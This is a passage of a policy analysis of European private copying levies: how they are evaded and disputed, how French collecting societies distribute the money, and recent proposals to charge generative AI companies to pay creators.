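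In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), the CJEU told the Austrian Supreme Court that a levy paid in another member state did not cancel the Austrian one. The levy compensates for copying, and moving a disc across a border produces no copies and no additional harm. Only the country where the user lives may charge for the copies. Whoever paid the levy in the wrong country may seek a refund there, under that country's own rules.

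Suppose a dealer buys 1,000 blank DVDs in Germany and sells them to French households. The purchase price includes €174 for the German levy, at the €0.174 per disc agreed for 2003. The dealer also owes €1,580 in France, at the 2007 rate of €1.58 per disc. The €174 should be refunded, but if a German wholesaler originally paid it, the wholesaler may be the only one who can claim the refund, and needs the dealer's export papers to do so. Companies told Vitorino during his mediation that such refunds could take months or even years. Until the refund arrives, the dealer bears €1,754 in levies if it declares the sales in France and €174 if it doesn't.

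Jääskinen had suggested in the *Opus* case that a seller who had already paid a comparable levy at home should not have to pay again. This would have spared dealers the paperwork but rewarded them for moving to a country with a low levy. In the example, French rightsholders would have lost €1.41 on every DVD.

### How much went undeclared?

Soulier Avocats reports that French collecting societies failed to collect 25% of the levies on CDs, 40% on MP3 players and 57% on DVDs. The firm does not say who made the estimate, which compares the money collected with what total sales in France should have produced. For MP3 players the shortfall was €14.2 million, which implies that the societies collected about €21 million of a possible €35.5 million.

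Soulier Avocats attributes the whole shortfall on MP3 players to purchases abroad and "parallel channels" that escape the levy, but there are probably other causes. Some devices carry no levy because professionals buy them, and some manufacturers withhold payment during a dispute. The firm says that exempting media for professional use reduces revenue by at least 20%, but does not explain whether the shortfall estimate allows for this. The percentages are therefore better read as upper limits on undeclared sales.

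The best Dutch figure comes from Stichting de Thuiskopie, which told the CJEU that a single seller, Opus, accounted for about a third of all blank media sold in the Netherlands. Thuiskopie was a party to the case, but Opus knew its own sales, had good reason to object if the estimate was much too high, and did not contradict it. So it is plausible that a quarter or more of the levy on discs went unpaid in both countries at the time.

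These figures are a poor guide to today's levy, most of which comes from phones. Copie France told the Commission copie privée in December 2025 that it collects from a few brand manufacturers and many importers and online resellers. A large phone brand can hardly hide its French sales. Evasion is more likely among the small importers and resellers, who are harder to find and have less to lose if caught.

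*French Industry Attacks Private Copy Fees As Levy Debate Grows* (Standeford, 2007) reported that some French online shops that charged the levy had stopped selling blank media because their customers were buying from foreign websites. Another French online shop, Rue du Commerce, sued foreign competitors for not telling French customers about the levy. The Paris appeal court rejected this claim in March 2007, ruling that the sellers had no legal duty to inform them. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that part of the ruling in 2008, and Rue du Commerce won €100,000 in damages in 2010.

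Rue du Commerce also sued the collecting societies. In December 2011 a court in Nanterre ordered them to pay Rue du Commerce €1 million, partly because they had been grossly negligent in failing to collect the levy from people who bought abroad. But the court also thought that collecting from individual consumers was impossible in practice and that distributors should pay in advance. Copie France said it would appeal.

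The two awards show that one retailer persuaded courts of its losses, but they do not measure the damage to French shops as a whole. Alaoui and colleagues found it hard to say with certainty whether the levy distorts competition in France. They accepted that online shopping had increased competition from sellers who escape the levy, and that a levy can hurt domestic sellers when it is high relative to the product's price. Phone refurbishers had made this complaint because their customers are very price-sensitive.

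### Refusing to pay

A manufacturer that disputes a levy can openly declare its sales, refuse to pay and wait for a court to rule. This delay can be profitable. Kretschmer reported €192 million in contested phone levies for 2010. If manufacturers earned 4% a year on that money during a five-year dispute, they would gain about €38 million even if they lost and then paid the full amount without interest. Rightsholders would go without the money for those five years, which gives them a reason to settle for less.

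But the €192 million was a claim, and nobody yet knew how much of it manufacturers owed. Collecting societies have sometimes demanded very high rates at first. DIGITALEUROPE says they asked for over €35 per phone in Germany and over €70 in Sweden before the two sides reached agreements. A company that receives a bill like that has a good reason to refuse it, apart from anything it might earn from the delay.

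Delay also weakens the link between the levy and the people who copy. While the dispute lasts, a manufacturer has to set prices without knowing what it will owe. Suppose the disputed levy is €10 per phone. If the manufacturer adds €10 to the price and wins in court, it keeps money its customers paid for a levy it never owed. If it leaves the price alone and loses, it must pay €10 on every phone it has already sold and can't recover the money from those customers.

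In France, some companies have withheld the levy, while others have paid it and then sued for a refund. The rate-setting commission extended the levy to tablets in January 2011. In May 2013, a Paris court ordered Apple to pay Copie France €5 million immediately for iPads sold in 2011 (Blocman, 2013, *Private Copies*). Imation, which made blank discs, sued Copie France to recover levies it had paid since December 2002, and the case was still in the courts in 2021 (Cour de cassation, 2021).

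French courts have since made it less rewarding to challenge a rate. In March 2016, in a case between Sony and Copie France, the Cour de cassation ruled that when a court annuls a decision of the commission, judges must determine themselves what the company owes (Spitz 2016, *France*). A manufacturer that gets a rate annulled may therefore pay less, but it still has to pay something.

Vitorino proposed deadlines to shorten the disputes. A country would decide within one month of a new product's launch whether the levy applied, set a provisional rate within three months and set a final one within six. The final rate would preferably not exceed the provisional one, and if it did, companies could pay the difference in instalments. The timetable looks optimistic. France's Commission copie privée had the results of its latest copying survey in early 2025, but that December it was still planning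 the meetings where it would use them to set new rates for phones, which were already subject to the levy. A provisional rate would still help if companies had to pay it during the dispute.

### Finding the sellers

In November 2007 GESAC published a list of proposed enforcement measures, which Standeford describes. GESAC wanted countries to consider making non-payment a crime and to hold every outlet liable, including retailers, online resellers and stands at trade fairs. Importers would have to declare all goods subject to the levy. Collecting societies could audit the companies that owe it and see VAT records of cross-border trade. Distance sellers would pay the levy of the customer's country, and internet intermediaries would block websites that did not pay.

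Access to VAT records may be the most useful of these measures. An audit can catch a company that declares 1,000 phones and sells 1,500, but tax records could also reveal importers unknown to the collecting society, if they pay VAT. Criminal penalties are less promising. France threatened consumers with prison, but the threat had little effect because they did not know about the levy.

Joint liability lets a collecting society claim the levy from a retailer if the importer has not paid, which gives retailers a reason to avoid suspiciously cheap suppliers. But an honest shop could end up paying for a supplier's fraud, so shops need a way to check that the levy was paid. An invoice that lists the levy separately would help. Vitorino recommended showing the levy throughout the sales chain for this reason, and also showing it to the final customer.

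In December 2011, France adopted a rule requiring sellers to tell customers how much of the price is levy. The law firm Soulier Avocats hoped that informed customers might return to French shops to avoid dealing with Copie France, which collects the levy, themselves, but doubted that people who bought abroad would always pay. Customers who learn that €42 of the price of a €60 pack is levy may also start looking for a foreign website.

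### Should the shop pay instead of the importer?

Vitorino's main recommendations were to collect the levy from the retailer, and only in the country where the final customer lives. Some companies wanted a levy due once, where a product is made or first enters the EU. He rejected this because importers would bring their goods in through a country with a low levy or none.

Under his plan, a phone could pass from a Dutch importer to a Belgian wholesaler and then a French shop without anyone owing a levy. The shop would pay the French levy when it sold the phone to a private customer. Nobody would have to claim refunds from the Netherlands or Belgium, and the shop would not have to finance the levy on unsold phones. To help collecting societies follow the goods, manufacturers and importers would report their buyers, and would owe the levy themselves if they could not show who those buyers were.

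Collecting societies and others objected that there are far more retailers than importers. They also feared losing the agreements they had negotiated with manufacturers' associations, because retailers are less well organised. Vitorino replied that in many countries a few large chains sell most of the devices. He accepted that the plan would work only if the rates were very simple, and thought a shop should not have to apply more than a handful.

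The plan to collect the levy from shops would end double payment, but it could make evasion easier. German legislators in 1965 saw an advantage in charging a few well-known manufacturers, and collecting from shops would give up some of that advantage. Small online sellers, who are the most likely to evade the levy, would owe it directly, and manufacturers' reports would not cover goods that a small seller imports from outside the EU.

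In 2024 DIGITALEUROPE reported that companies were still declaring a device in one country, reclaiming the levy when they exported it and declaring it again in the next, a problem Vitorino had tried to solve. Sweden and Belgium have partly addressed this through registered wholesalers, but France and the Netherlands have not. In Greece, one company could receive up to 72 invoices a quarter from 18 collecting societies.

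The levy could also be collected from online marketplaces. A marketplace that hosts thousands of small foreign sellers is easy to find, usually handles their payments and knows where the customers live. Making it liable would extend the argument for charging manufacturers in 1965, because marketplaces now occupy a similar position. The *Opus* ruling does not settle whether a marketplace is liable, because Opus sold its own goods. A marketplace would also need to know whether someone had already paid the levy on a particular phone, or it would charge honest sellers twice.

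## Who has received the money?

Copie France collects the French levy but does not pay artists. It passes the money on every month to other collecting societies, as its representative told the Commission copie privée in December 2025. Alaoui and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. Copie France divides the money among music, film and television, text, and images, in proportion to the copies that people report in the usage surveys. Text and images together get about 8%.
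2. The law fixes the shares within each field. For music, authors get half, performers a quarter and producers a quarter. For film and television, each of these groups gets a third. For text and images, authors and publishers get half each.
3. Societies that represent the same group agree how to split its share. The two performers' societies, Adami and Spedidam, divide the music money equally, but Adami takes 80% of the film and television money.
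4. Each society sets aside a quarter for cultural projects, as the law requires. It deducts its costs from the rest and pays what remains to its members.

The table follows €100 of levy for copied music, assuming that costs take 8% of the money meant for individuals.

| Group | Share by law | Cultural projects | Costs | Left to pay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | €50.00 | €12.50 | €3.00 | €34.50 |
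| Performers | €25.00 | €6.25 | €1.50 | €17.25 |
| Producers | €25.00 | €6.25 | €1.50 | €17.25 |
| Total | €100.00 | €25.00 | €6.00 | €69.00 |

Most societies that clearly report their levy costs deduct between 6% and 15%, which would leave between €64 and €70 to pay out. Music publishers also take part of the authors' share.

CFC, a French society that handles copying of newspapers and books, received €2,822,205 for the press from Copie France in 2024, according to its *Répartition de vos droits* (2025). It set aside €705,551 for cultural projects, kept €63,500 for its costs, put €51,329 in reserve and released €40,797 from a reserve it had made in 2019. That left press publishers with €2.04 million, or 72% of what CFC had received. The costs were only 3% of the money left after the cultural projects were funded, while CFC's *Rapport d'activité et de transparence 2025* puts its average deduction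 on all the rights it manages at 10.15%. Levy money may be cheaper to handle because it comes from a single payer. But CFC describes the €2,822,205 as net, so it leaves out anything Copie France had already deducted.

Levy money for music often passes through more intermediaries. SACEM, the society for songwriters and composers, receives its share through another society, SDRM, which redistributes none of it. The record producers' share goes through SCPA, whose only role is to split it between two further societies. Each intermediary can add delay and costs. In 2022 the inspectors also thought that AVA, an intermediary for the visual arts, should no longer be needed for the levy, but AVA's *Rapport de transparence 2024* still lists private copying among its tasks. Some insiders share the criticism. In Adami's annual report (2026), Anne Bouvier calls French collective management too fragmented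 and counts about thirty societies.

### How three countries divide the same €100

Other countries divide the money differently. These are the shares of €100 for copied music, before costs, according to the national rules that Kretschmer compiled for 2009:

| Recipient | France | Netherlands | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural and social projects | €25.00 | none | €33.00 |
| Authors | €37.50 | €40.00 | €22.33 |
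| Performers | €18.75 | €30.00 | €22.33 |
| Producers | €18.75 | €30.00 | €22.33 |

These shares are unlikely to reflect the harm from copying, because a copied song would then have to cost the singer as much as the songwriter in Denmark but only half as much in France. The shares look like political bargains, and French legislators openly meant to help performers, who were new to this kind of payment.

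The levy did help performers. Under a French industry agreement of May 2022, a record producer must pay the performer at least 11% or 13% of what it receives from a streaming platform, depending on whether it distributes its own records. The levy gives performers and producers equal shares, so out of every €100 that the two groups receive together, performers get €50 from the levy and may get as little as €11 from streaming. Performers have a good reason to support the levy, but that reason concerns their bargaining power with record companies and has little to do with private copying.

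### Guessing which songs people copied

A society also has to decide which members to pay, without knowing whose work people copied. Most French societies pay members in proportion to their other royalties, notably from streaming. Some societies for text and images share part of the money equally, and Adami directs a small amount to particular kinds of music.

Streaming data are a convenient measure of popularity, but it is doubtful that they show what people copy. Suppose one band has millions of streams, while another sells CDs at concerts to fans who copy them onto their phones. Dividing the levy money by streams would give nearly all of it to the first band, even if people copied only the second band's music. If streaming subscribers rarely copy, as Copie France's own representative maintains, paid streams mostly reflect the tastes of people who cause little of the harm.

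The usage surveys cannot correct this. Those from 2016 to 2020 had too few respondents to give significant results even for broad kinds of written work, let alone individual books. The survey completed in 2025 had a larger sample, but no survey of a few thousand people could cover the works of 200,000 authors and performers. A fund paid for by AI companies would face the same difficulty if nobody could tell which works a model had used.

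### Half received less than €80

The inspectors asked eight French societies for anonymous lists of what they had paid each author and performer in 2020. Nearly 200,000 people had received levy money. Half of them got less than €80, and the average was €600.

The average may be too high. Weighting each society's average by its number of recipients gives about €410, and people belonging to several societies probably account for only a small part of the difference between the two averages. The chair of the Commission copie privée has said the inspectors' report contains some inaccuracies, but he did not list them. In either case, a few large payments raise the average far above what most people receive.

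| Society | Median payment | Average payment | Share going to the top 1% | Levy as share of all rights income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACEM (songwriters and composers) | €20 | €480 | 54% | 6% |
| SACD (theatre, film and television authors) | €225 | €1,380 | 32% | 6% |
| Adami (performers) | €113 | €660 | 32% | 47% |
| SOFIA (book authors) | €128 | €262 | 11% | 65% |
| SAIF (visual artists) | €203 | €376 | 15% | 71% |

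The shares of the top 1% are calculated from the inspectors' averages. At SACEM, about 355 people received an average of €26,107 each, while 88% of recipients shared a tenth of the money.

This inequality may be justified. If people mostly copy famous songs, famous songwriters suffer most of the harm and should receive most of the compensation. But the inequality makes the levy a weak form of support for struggling artists. Giving them much more would require departing from the harm test.

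Producers receive larger sums because they are companies with many works. About 1,600 of them were paid directly. The median payment was €1,480, and the average was almost €29,000. The money equaled between 1% and 4% of the value they added, and mattered most to the smallest firms.

For most authors and performers, the levy made up more than 40% of their rights income. This figure and the 6% for SACEM can both be true if a few people receive most of the other royalties. Suppose nine songwriters each receive €20 from the levy and €20 in other royalties, while a tenth receives €600 from the levy and €15,000 in other royalties. The levy is then half of the rights income of each of the first nine, but about 5% of the money paid to all ten.

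Rights income includes only what the collecting societies pay. It excludes concert fees, wages and earnings from a day job, so the 40% is not a share of artists' total income. For a median recipient, the 40% could be €80 out of €200 in rights income. The inspectors considered matching the payments to tax and social security records, which would have shown how much the levy contributed to recipients' total income. They dropped the plan because it would have taken too long and the societies were reluctant to supply names.

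### Six songwriters in Belgium

A small Belgian sample gives a very different impression. Kretschmer reports the 2009 accounts of six music authors at the society SABAM, which Younison, a lobbying platform for artists, had gathered. The levy made up 0.19% to 0.65% of their rights income. The most successful, who had reached the American dance charts and sold 650,000 albums, earned €164,497 in rights income, of which €582 came from the levy. The other five received between €27 and €65 from the levy. Kretschmer concluded that such sums were unlikely to affect anyone's decision to write new music.

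Much of the difference comes from who is in each group. The six Belgians all wrote music and had sold at least 32,000 albums each, so they had plenty of other royalties. The French figures include thousands of people with almost no other royalties, as well as visual artists and book authors, whose societies collect little else for them. France's levy also raised €2.60 per inhabitant in 2009, compared with €1.20 in Belgium.

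These reasons don't explain everything. The levy supplied 4% of SABAM's total revenue that year, about ten times its share of the six authors' combined income. SABAM may have paid more of the levy to other kinds of members, or the six may have been unusual. Six statements chosen by a campaign group aren't enough to tell. They do show that the levy can be trivial for a successful songwriter, but the French data, which cover nearly every recipient, are much better evidence of how the money is distributed.

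### Festivals instead of cheques

The quarter of the levy reserved for culture supplies about €75 million of the €100–120 million that French collecting societies spend on cultural projects each year. The societies make more than 10,000 grants a year. In 2020, two thirds of the budget went to new creative work, 27% to live performance, 4% to arts education and 3% to training for artists. Music festivals rely heavily on this money. Three music societies gave them €12.3 million in 2019, nearly as much as the €13.7 million that the culture ministry's regional offices and the national centre for popular music gave in 2017.

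Austrian law required collecting societies to pay half of the levy, after costs, to social and cultural institutions. If that half did not count as compensation for copying, Amazon could argue in its dispute with the Austrian society Austro-Mechana that it did not owe the levy. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against this argument in 2013. It held that EU law does not require countries to pay all the compensation in cash, and that rightsholders may receive part of it indirectly. It also noted that nobody can establish who copied which work, so payments to individuals are imprecise anyway.

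The court required that the institutions actually benefit the people entitled to compensation and that their rules not discriminate. The rules may not exclude foreigners, either openly or in practice.

The Austrian rules fitted the first condition fairly well, since social funds had to give priority to rightsholders in hardship and cultural funds had to promote rightsholders' interests. Some French spending fits it less well. A school workshop mainly benefits the pupils, and a festival may pay performers whose recordings nobody has copied. The inspectors asked for a clearer definition of what the quarter may support, including whether it may go to trade unions and to artists in need. During the pandemic, the government let societies use the money for emergency aid to their members. This aid was closer to compensation than festival funding is, but the societies did not have to publish who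 received it.

The ban on discrimination is also hard to apply. When people in France copy songs by a Danish band, a quarter of the levy money goes to cultural projects before the band gets anything. The band may be free to apply for a French grant, but it probably won't know the grant exists.

Artists' organisations defend these funds as a benefit to everyone. A representative of AVA told the Commission copie privée that the quarter contributes to the country's cultural vitality. CISAC reports that more than 20 countries reserve levy money by law for social or cultural purposes, such as artists' pensions, education, music festivals and films. These may well be good uses of public money, but the people whose work is copied most give up the most to fund them, and it is not obvious why they should pay for festivals on everyone else's behalf.

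### Book publishers and record producers

*Hewlett Packard v Reprobel* concerned whether publishers could take half of the authors' compensation. Reprobel, a Belgian collecting society, wanted €49.20 for each multifunction printer that HP sold, and Belgian law divided these payments equally between authors and publishers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the Belgian arrangement in 2015. The 2001 directive gives the right to control copying to authors, performers, record producers, film producers and broadcasters, but not to book and newspaper publishers, so in law these publishers suffer no harm from private copying. A country may not give them part of the authors' compensation unless the publishers must let the authors benefit from it, at least indirectly.

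The court's reasoning is tidy but produces an odd result. A record company that invests in an album is entitled to compensation, while a publisher that invests in a book is not, although copying could reduce either one's sales. The court did not compare their losses because it only had to check who was on the list.

Intellectual Property Watch's *Publishers Not Entitled To Compensation Under Reprography Exception, EU High Court Rules* reported that the international federation of reproduction rights organisations objected to the court's judgment, while Reprobel thought countries could still create a separate payment for publishers. The EU then changed the law through Article 16 of its 2019 copyright directive, which lets countries give publishers a share of the compensation when an author has transferred or licensed rights to them.

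### Money that nobody claims

Sometimes a collecting society cannot find the person it owes. In France, money still unpaid for this reason after five years goes to cultural projects. This is better than letting the society keep it, but the society still gets money to award as grants when it fails to find a rightsholder.

A larger source of unpaid money, separate from the levy, was the royalties that French societies collect when radio stations and public venues play recorded music. The societies used to withhold the share of performers from countries without a reciprocal agreement, mostly Americans, and spend it on the same cultural projects. The EU's Court of Justice ended this in September 2020, and the projects now depend more on the levy.

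Weak oversight made such problems harder to notice. When the European Commission prepared a directive on collecting societies, it found that some countries supervised them inadequately and that rightsholders, especially foreign ones, knew too little about how societies collected, handled and distributed their money to exercise proper control. The directive, adopted in 2014, requires societies to hold a members' meeting at least once a year, tell each rightsholder annually what they received and what the society deducted, and publish a yearly report that covers cultural spending.

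France adopted these rules in 2016 and 2017. The Commission de contrôle des organismes de gestion des droits d'auteur et des droits voisins, which supervises French societies, reviews the results in *Les obligations de transparence et d'information des organismes de gestion collective* (2025). The commission's first check, in 2019, found that most societies had made the changes, but that SCPA, the intermediary for record producers, had not updated its rules because its two members were in conflict over its future. By 2025 all 24 societies met their legal duties on transparency, though some still had to present the information more clearly.

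The supervisors also found that rightsholders rarely used the new procedures for formal complaints and expert investigations. Most may be satisfied, but someone who receives €80 a year also has little reason to dispute the amount. Public reports may therefore matter more than complaints, but in 2022 the reports still had gaps. Some societies did not separate the cost of distributing the levy from their other costs, and the inspectors had to make a special request for data on individual payments. Spedidam supplied figures only for its levy payments, so nobody could calculate how much these payments mattered to its members.

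### What a bigger levy would add

CISAC defends the levy as a small charge that gives creators a reliable income. It estimates the cost at €3.19 per person in a household of four with many devices and €1.14 per person for an elderly couple with few. Adami hopes for more revenue from extending the levy to computers and cloud storage, but Élizabeth Le Hot points out in Adami's annual report that artists gain nothing until that happens.

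In 2022 Alaoui and colleagues estimated that charging the levy on refurbished devices and computers could raise French collections from nearly €300 million a year to €380 million, not counting the effect of any general exemption for businesses. If collecting societies divided the extra money as they did in 2020, the median author or performer would gain about €20 a year. The top 1% at SACEM would gain an average of about €7,000.

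## Which proposals would charge AI companies to pay creators?

Creators' organisations now also want payment from companies that sell generative AI, systems that produce text, images, music or video on request. They object that the companies trained their models on huge numbers of copyrighted works, often without paying, and that the models now produce songs, articles and pictures that compete with human work, even when a particular output doesn't copy anyone's work.

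EU law covers the first complaint only in part. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Rightsholders receive nothing unless they opt out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website, in which case an AI company needs a licence to use their works. The directive has no rule about output that merely competes with those works.

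Several proposals would fill these gaps with a levy on something other than hardware. As with the private copying levy, payment would be compulsory and would usually go through collecting societies.

### Charging for what the model produces

Martin Senftleben, a copyright professor in Amsterdam, suggested an AI levy in 2023 in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*. The money would have gone to social and cultural funds for human authors. A later article, Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, develops the idea into a payment to the authors themselves:

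1. A user asks an AI service for a story, a song or a picture.
2. If the result would be original enough for copyright had a person made it, the provider owes a payment. The law might also charge users.
3. A collecting society receives the money and passes it to the societies for music, text and other fields.
4. These societies divide it among authors and other rightsholders.

The precedent is radio, where EU law already requires broadcasters to pay a single equitable remuneration when they play commercial records. Senftleben does not name a rate for AI.

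His test would exclude the least creative output, such as a list of opening hours, but a short story would probably pass. A provider that answers millions of requests a day cannot have a lawyer read every answer, so somebody would have to estimate from a sample how much of the output passes. That could lead to the same arguments as the French copying surveys. Software is a particular problem because copyright protects original programs too, and it is not obvious that a company should pay novelists when its model writes code.

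Senftleben would charge output rather than training for two reasons. EU law already regulates training but not output, which leaves national parliaments free to act. A company can also train its model in the United States or China, where European copyright may not apply, whereas people use the model wherever the company offers it.

The German government also relies on the second reason. It proposed a European payment for AI output in its reply to a European Commission consultation on copyright, according to dpa-AFX's news report of 27 November, *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) noted in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* that the government had not published the reply by the next day. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had outlined the idea in a speech on 9 November. She cited a Munich court that had applied US law to the training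 in the United States of Suno, a music generator that GEMA was suing. A rule that covered only training would therefore miss much of what European rightsholders complain about.

Under the German plan, AI providers would pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human works, even if nobody can recognise a particular work in it. Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to rightsholders who let AI companies train on their works for free. Others could opt out and negotiate licences, as Warner Music and Universal Music have done (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*).

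Most rightsholders would find the choice easy. A photographer with no licence offers would stay in the levy scheme if it could be expected to bring in €30 a year. A record company would opt out if it could get €5 million for a licence and €500,000 from the levy.

A levy is harder to set when large rightsholders opt out of it. Suppose a company with a music generator owes a levy of €10 million a year, and rightsholders with half of all music opt out and sell the company licences for €8 million. If the levy stays the same, the company pays €18 million in total, and the remaining rightsholders receive twice as much per song. If the levy falls by half, the company pays €13 million. Halving the levy seems fairer, but somebody would have to estimate how much of the training material the licences cover.

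### Charging for the service

Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, would charge both the providers and the operators of AI services a flat-rate levy. The money would also go to creators whose works no AI company has used. According to heise online's *Legal scholars*, he thinks they deserve it just as much because AI output competes with them too.

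Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, also proposed a levy in the *Financial Times*. Commercial AI providers, whether European, American or Chinese, would pay 1 to 1.5% of their European revenue into a central European fund for new content and the cultural sector. In return, they would no longer be liable for training on material accessible online. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* notes that the fund would not pay individual creators for their work.

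Mensch's offer resembles the 1% deal that AEG and Loewe Opta made with GEMA in the 1950s. The protection from lawsuits may be worth more to Mistral than the levy would cost, and larger foreign rivals would have to pay too. These advantages are a reason not to treat 1 to 1.5% as a neutral estimate of what creators are owed, though they don't make the proposal a bad one.

The charge would raise a lot of money only if AI companies had large revenues in Europe. To match the roughly €250 million that France's private copying levy raises each year, they would need European revenue of about €17 billion a year at a 1.5% rate, or €25 billion at 1%.

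The think tank Open Future published a more detailed scheme on 10 November 2026, after consulting Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes charging companies that commercially supply access in the EU to models trained on publicly available content. These companies would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from that access into a single European fund. Open Future has not proposed a percentage.

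Most of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. This second share reflects Keller's earlier white paper, *Beyond AI and copyright*, which argued for a levy to support everyone who produces, preserves and shares knowledge, not only rightsholders.

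In exchange, rightsholders could no longer opt out of training on content they make publicly available. They could still put it behind a paywall and sell licences. This suits a newspaper with subscribers better than an illustrator, who has to show pictures online to find customers.

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Levy base | Rate | Who pays | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
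| Senftleben | Generating content that would qualify for copyright if a person had made it | Literary and artistic output | Not stated | AI providers, possibly users | Authors and other rightsholders |
| Drexl | Providing or operating a generative AI service | AI services, at a flat rate | Not stated | Providers and operators | Authors and other creators, whether or not AI companies used their works |
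| Mistral | Marketing or operating AI models commercially in Europe | European revenue | 1–1.5% | Commercial providers | A fund for new content and culture |
| Open Future | Selling access in the EU to a model trained on public content | EU revenue from model access | Not stated | Companies that sell access | Creators, rightsholders, and keepers of public content such as libraries |
| German government | Generating content in the EU that competes with human work | Output | Not stated | AI providers | Rightsholders who allow free training |

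An Indian government working paper of December 2025 proposed a compulsory payment for AI training, linked to revenue. Collecting societies would distribute the money to registered rightsholders. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises the proposal for leaving out the wider public stock of information that AI companies also use.

### Why these levies leave the hardware alone

None of the five proposals puts a levy on chips or computers. Germany charged the makers of tape recorders because nobody could see who was copying at home. But an AI provider usually generates the song or picture on computers it owns or rents, and it has an account for each subscriber and bills them. The provider performs the act that creators want payment for, so there is less reason to charge for a device as a proxy.

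When people download an AI model and run it on their own computers, no provider counts the pictures they make, just as no one counted the copies people made at home. Open Future would exempt developing and releasing open-source models and charge only companies that supply them commercially. Home use of a free model would therefore lead to no payment, even if the pictures replace an illustrator's work.

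Revenue is also harder to measure for some services. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions knows what it earns from them, but one that offers a free chatbot inside a search engine may earn its money from advertising. Open Future says its scheme still needs a unit of use for "deemed model access", presumably to cover companies that use a model in their own products without selling access to it.

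Like the levy on tape recorders, a levy on all AI revenue would charge people whose use harms no creator. Under Mistral's proposal, a hospital that pays for AI to summarise patient notes would contribute as much per euro spent as an advertising agency that has stopped hiring illustrators. Charging only for output that competes with creators' work would avoid this in principle, but somebody would have to decide which output competes. Cornelißen thinks this is fairly clear for advertising copy or an image, but completely unclear for computer code.

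### Can creators charge for a style?

A levy on output needs a legal justification because most of the output it covers infringes nobody's copyright. Copyright protects a particular song but not the general style of a country ballad, which anyone may use. Senftleben would keep the ban on output that imitates protected parts of a work, so his levy has to cover output that takes only ideas and styles. He suggests three grounds:

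- **A charge for using the public domain.** Some legal scholars have long proposed that people who exploit works nobody owns should pay a fee to living authors. Senftleben would extend this to styles and ideas. Today's authors and performers would receive the money as a community because they maintain and develop the material that AI companies exploit.
- **A new right for what the model has learnt.** Training turns human works into numbers that represent patterns, and the model uses these numbers each time it answers a request. Parliament could give authors a right to payment for that use, without a right to forbid it.
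- **The three-step test.** International copyright law allows exceptions only in special cases, where they neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the rightsholder's interests. Senftleben argues that competition from AI output can cause unreasonable harm, and that payment can reduce it to an acceptable level. Germany's Federal Court of Justice used similar reasoning in a case about a document-copying service.

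The first ground does not require showing that a model used any particular author's work, so the charge looks much like a tax for culture. The second is more closely connected to training, but it would also apply to a model trained entirely on licensed works unless the law made an exception.

The third ground looks weaker since Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google Ireland*, the court's first case about generative AI. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot used the publisher's articles to answer questions. The Hungarian court hearing the case also asked the Court of Justice about training.

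The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, treats the training questions as hypothetical because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on these articles. Szpunar discusses them anyway, though he calls some of his views provisional. He accepts that training involves copying works, but finds that the text and data mining exception passes the three-step test because it neither conflicts with normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudices rightsholders. If the court agrees in a later case, it will be harder to argue that the test requires a payment, though Parliament could still create one on another ground.

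Szpunar's view of chatbot answers is more favourable to publishers. Gemini can search the web and base its answer on the articles it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Szpunar treats this as an online use of a press publication and thinks EU law can regulate it without exceeding its territorial limits. Whether the publisher can object then depends on circumstances such as whether the answer reproduces the article. Open Future's levy would leave such uses to licences, so a newspaper could receive levy money for training and still negotiate with Google over chatbot answers.

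Szpunar's opinion does not bind the court. He also warns that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of what AI may change. This suggests that a copyright levy would not pay for all the jobs that AI displaces.

### What the Parliament and the Commission want

The European Parliament prefers licences to levies. In March 2026 it adopted a non-binding resolution, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, in which it found current law insufficient for licensing works to AI companies (European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*). Parliament called for fair payment, including for past use, and for voluntary collective licences in each sector that would also cover individual creators and small firms. It also said rightsholders should keep the right to refuse the use of their works for training.

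ITPro reports that the Parliament also rejected a global licence that would let providers train their models in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Mistral's proposal is close to such a licence, and Open Future's would also remove the right to opt out of training on public content. The German plan fits the resolution better because it would still allow opting out.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has not promised to introduce a levy or to ban one. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission says it will look for ways to make licences easier to conclude. It is also studying a registry where rightsholders could record their refusals. The registry would use digital fingerprints to recognise a work wherever it appears online, whereas a notice on the author's own website does not cover copies on other sites.

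The European Commission asked for evidence on new copyright rules in May 2026, according to its *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026). It then held the consultation that Germany and Open Future answered. The Commission wants to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI companies to use copyrighted works. Open Future argues that individual licences cannot achieve both. Cornelißen reports that a package of laws touching on copyright is due in the second quarter of 2027. Fourteen countries, including France, Poland and Spain, joined a German initiative in November urging the Commission to act quickly, though they do not necessarily support Germany's levy.

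*KI und Urheberrecht* (Steiger, 2026) describes Swiss plans for both a payment and a duty to obtain licences. A reversed burden of proof would also help rightsholders who cannot see what a company used for training.

### Do licences already do the job?

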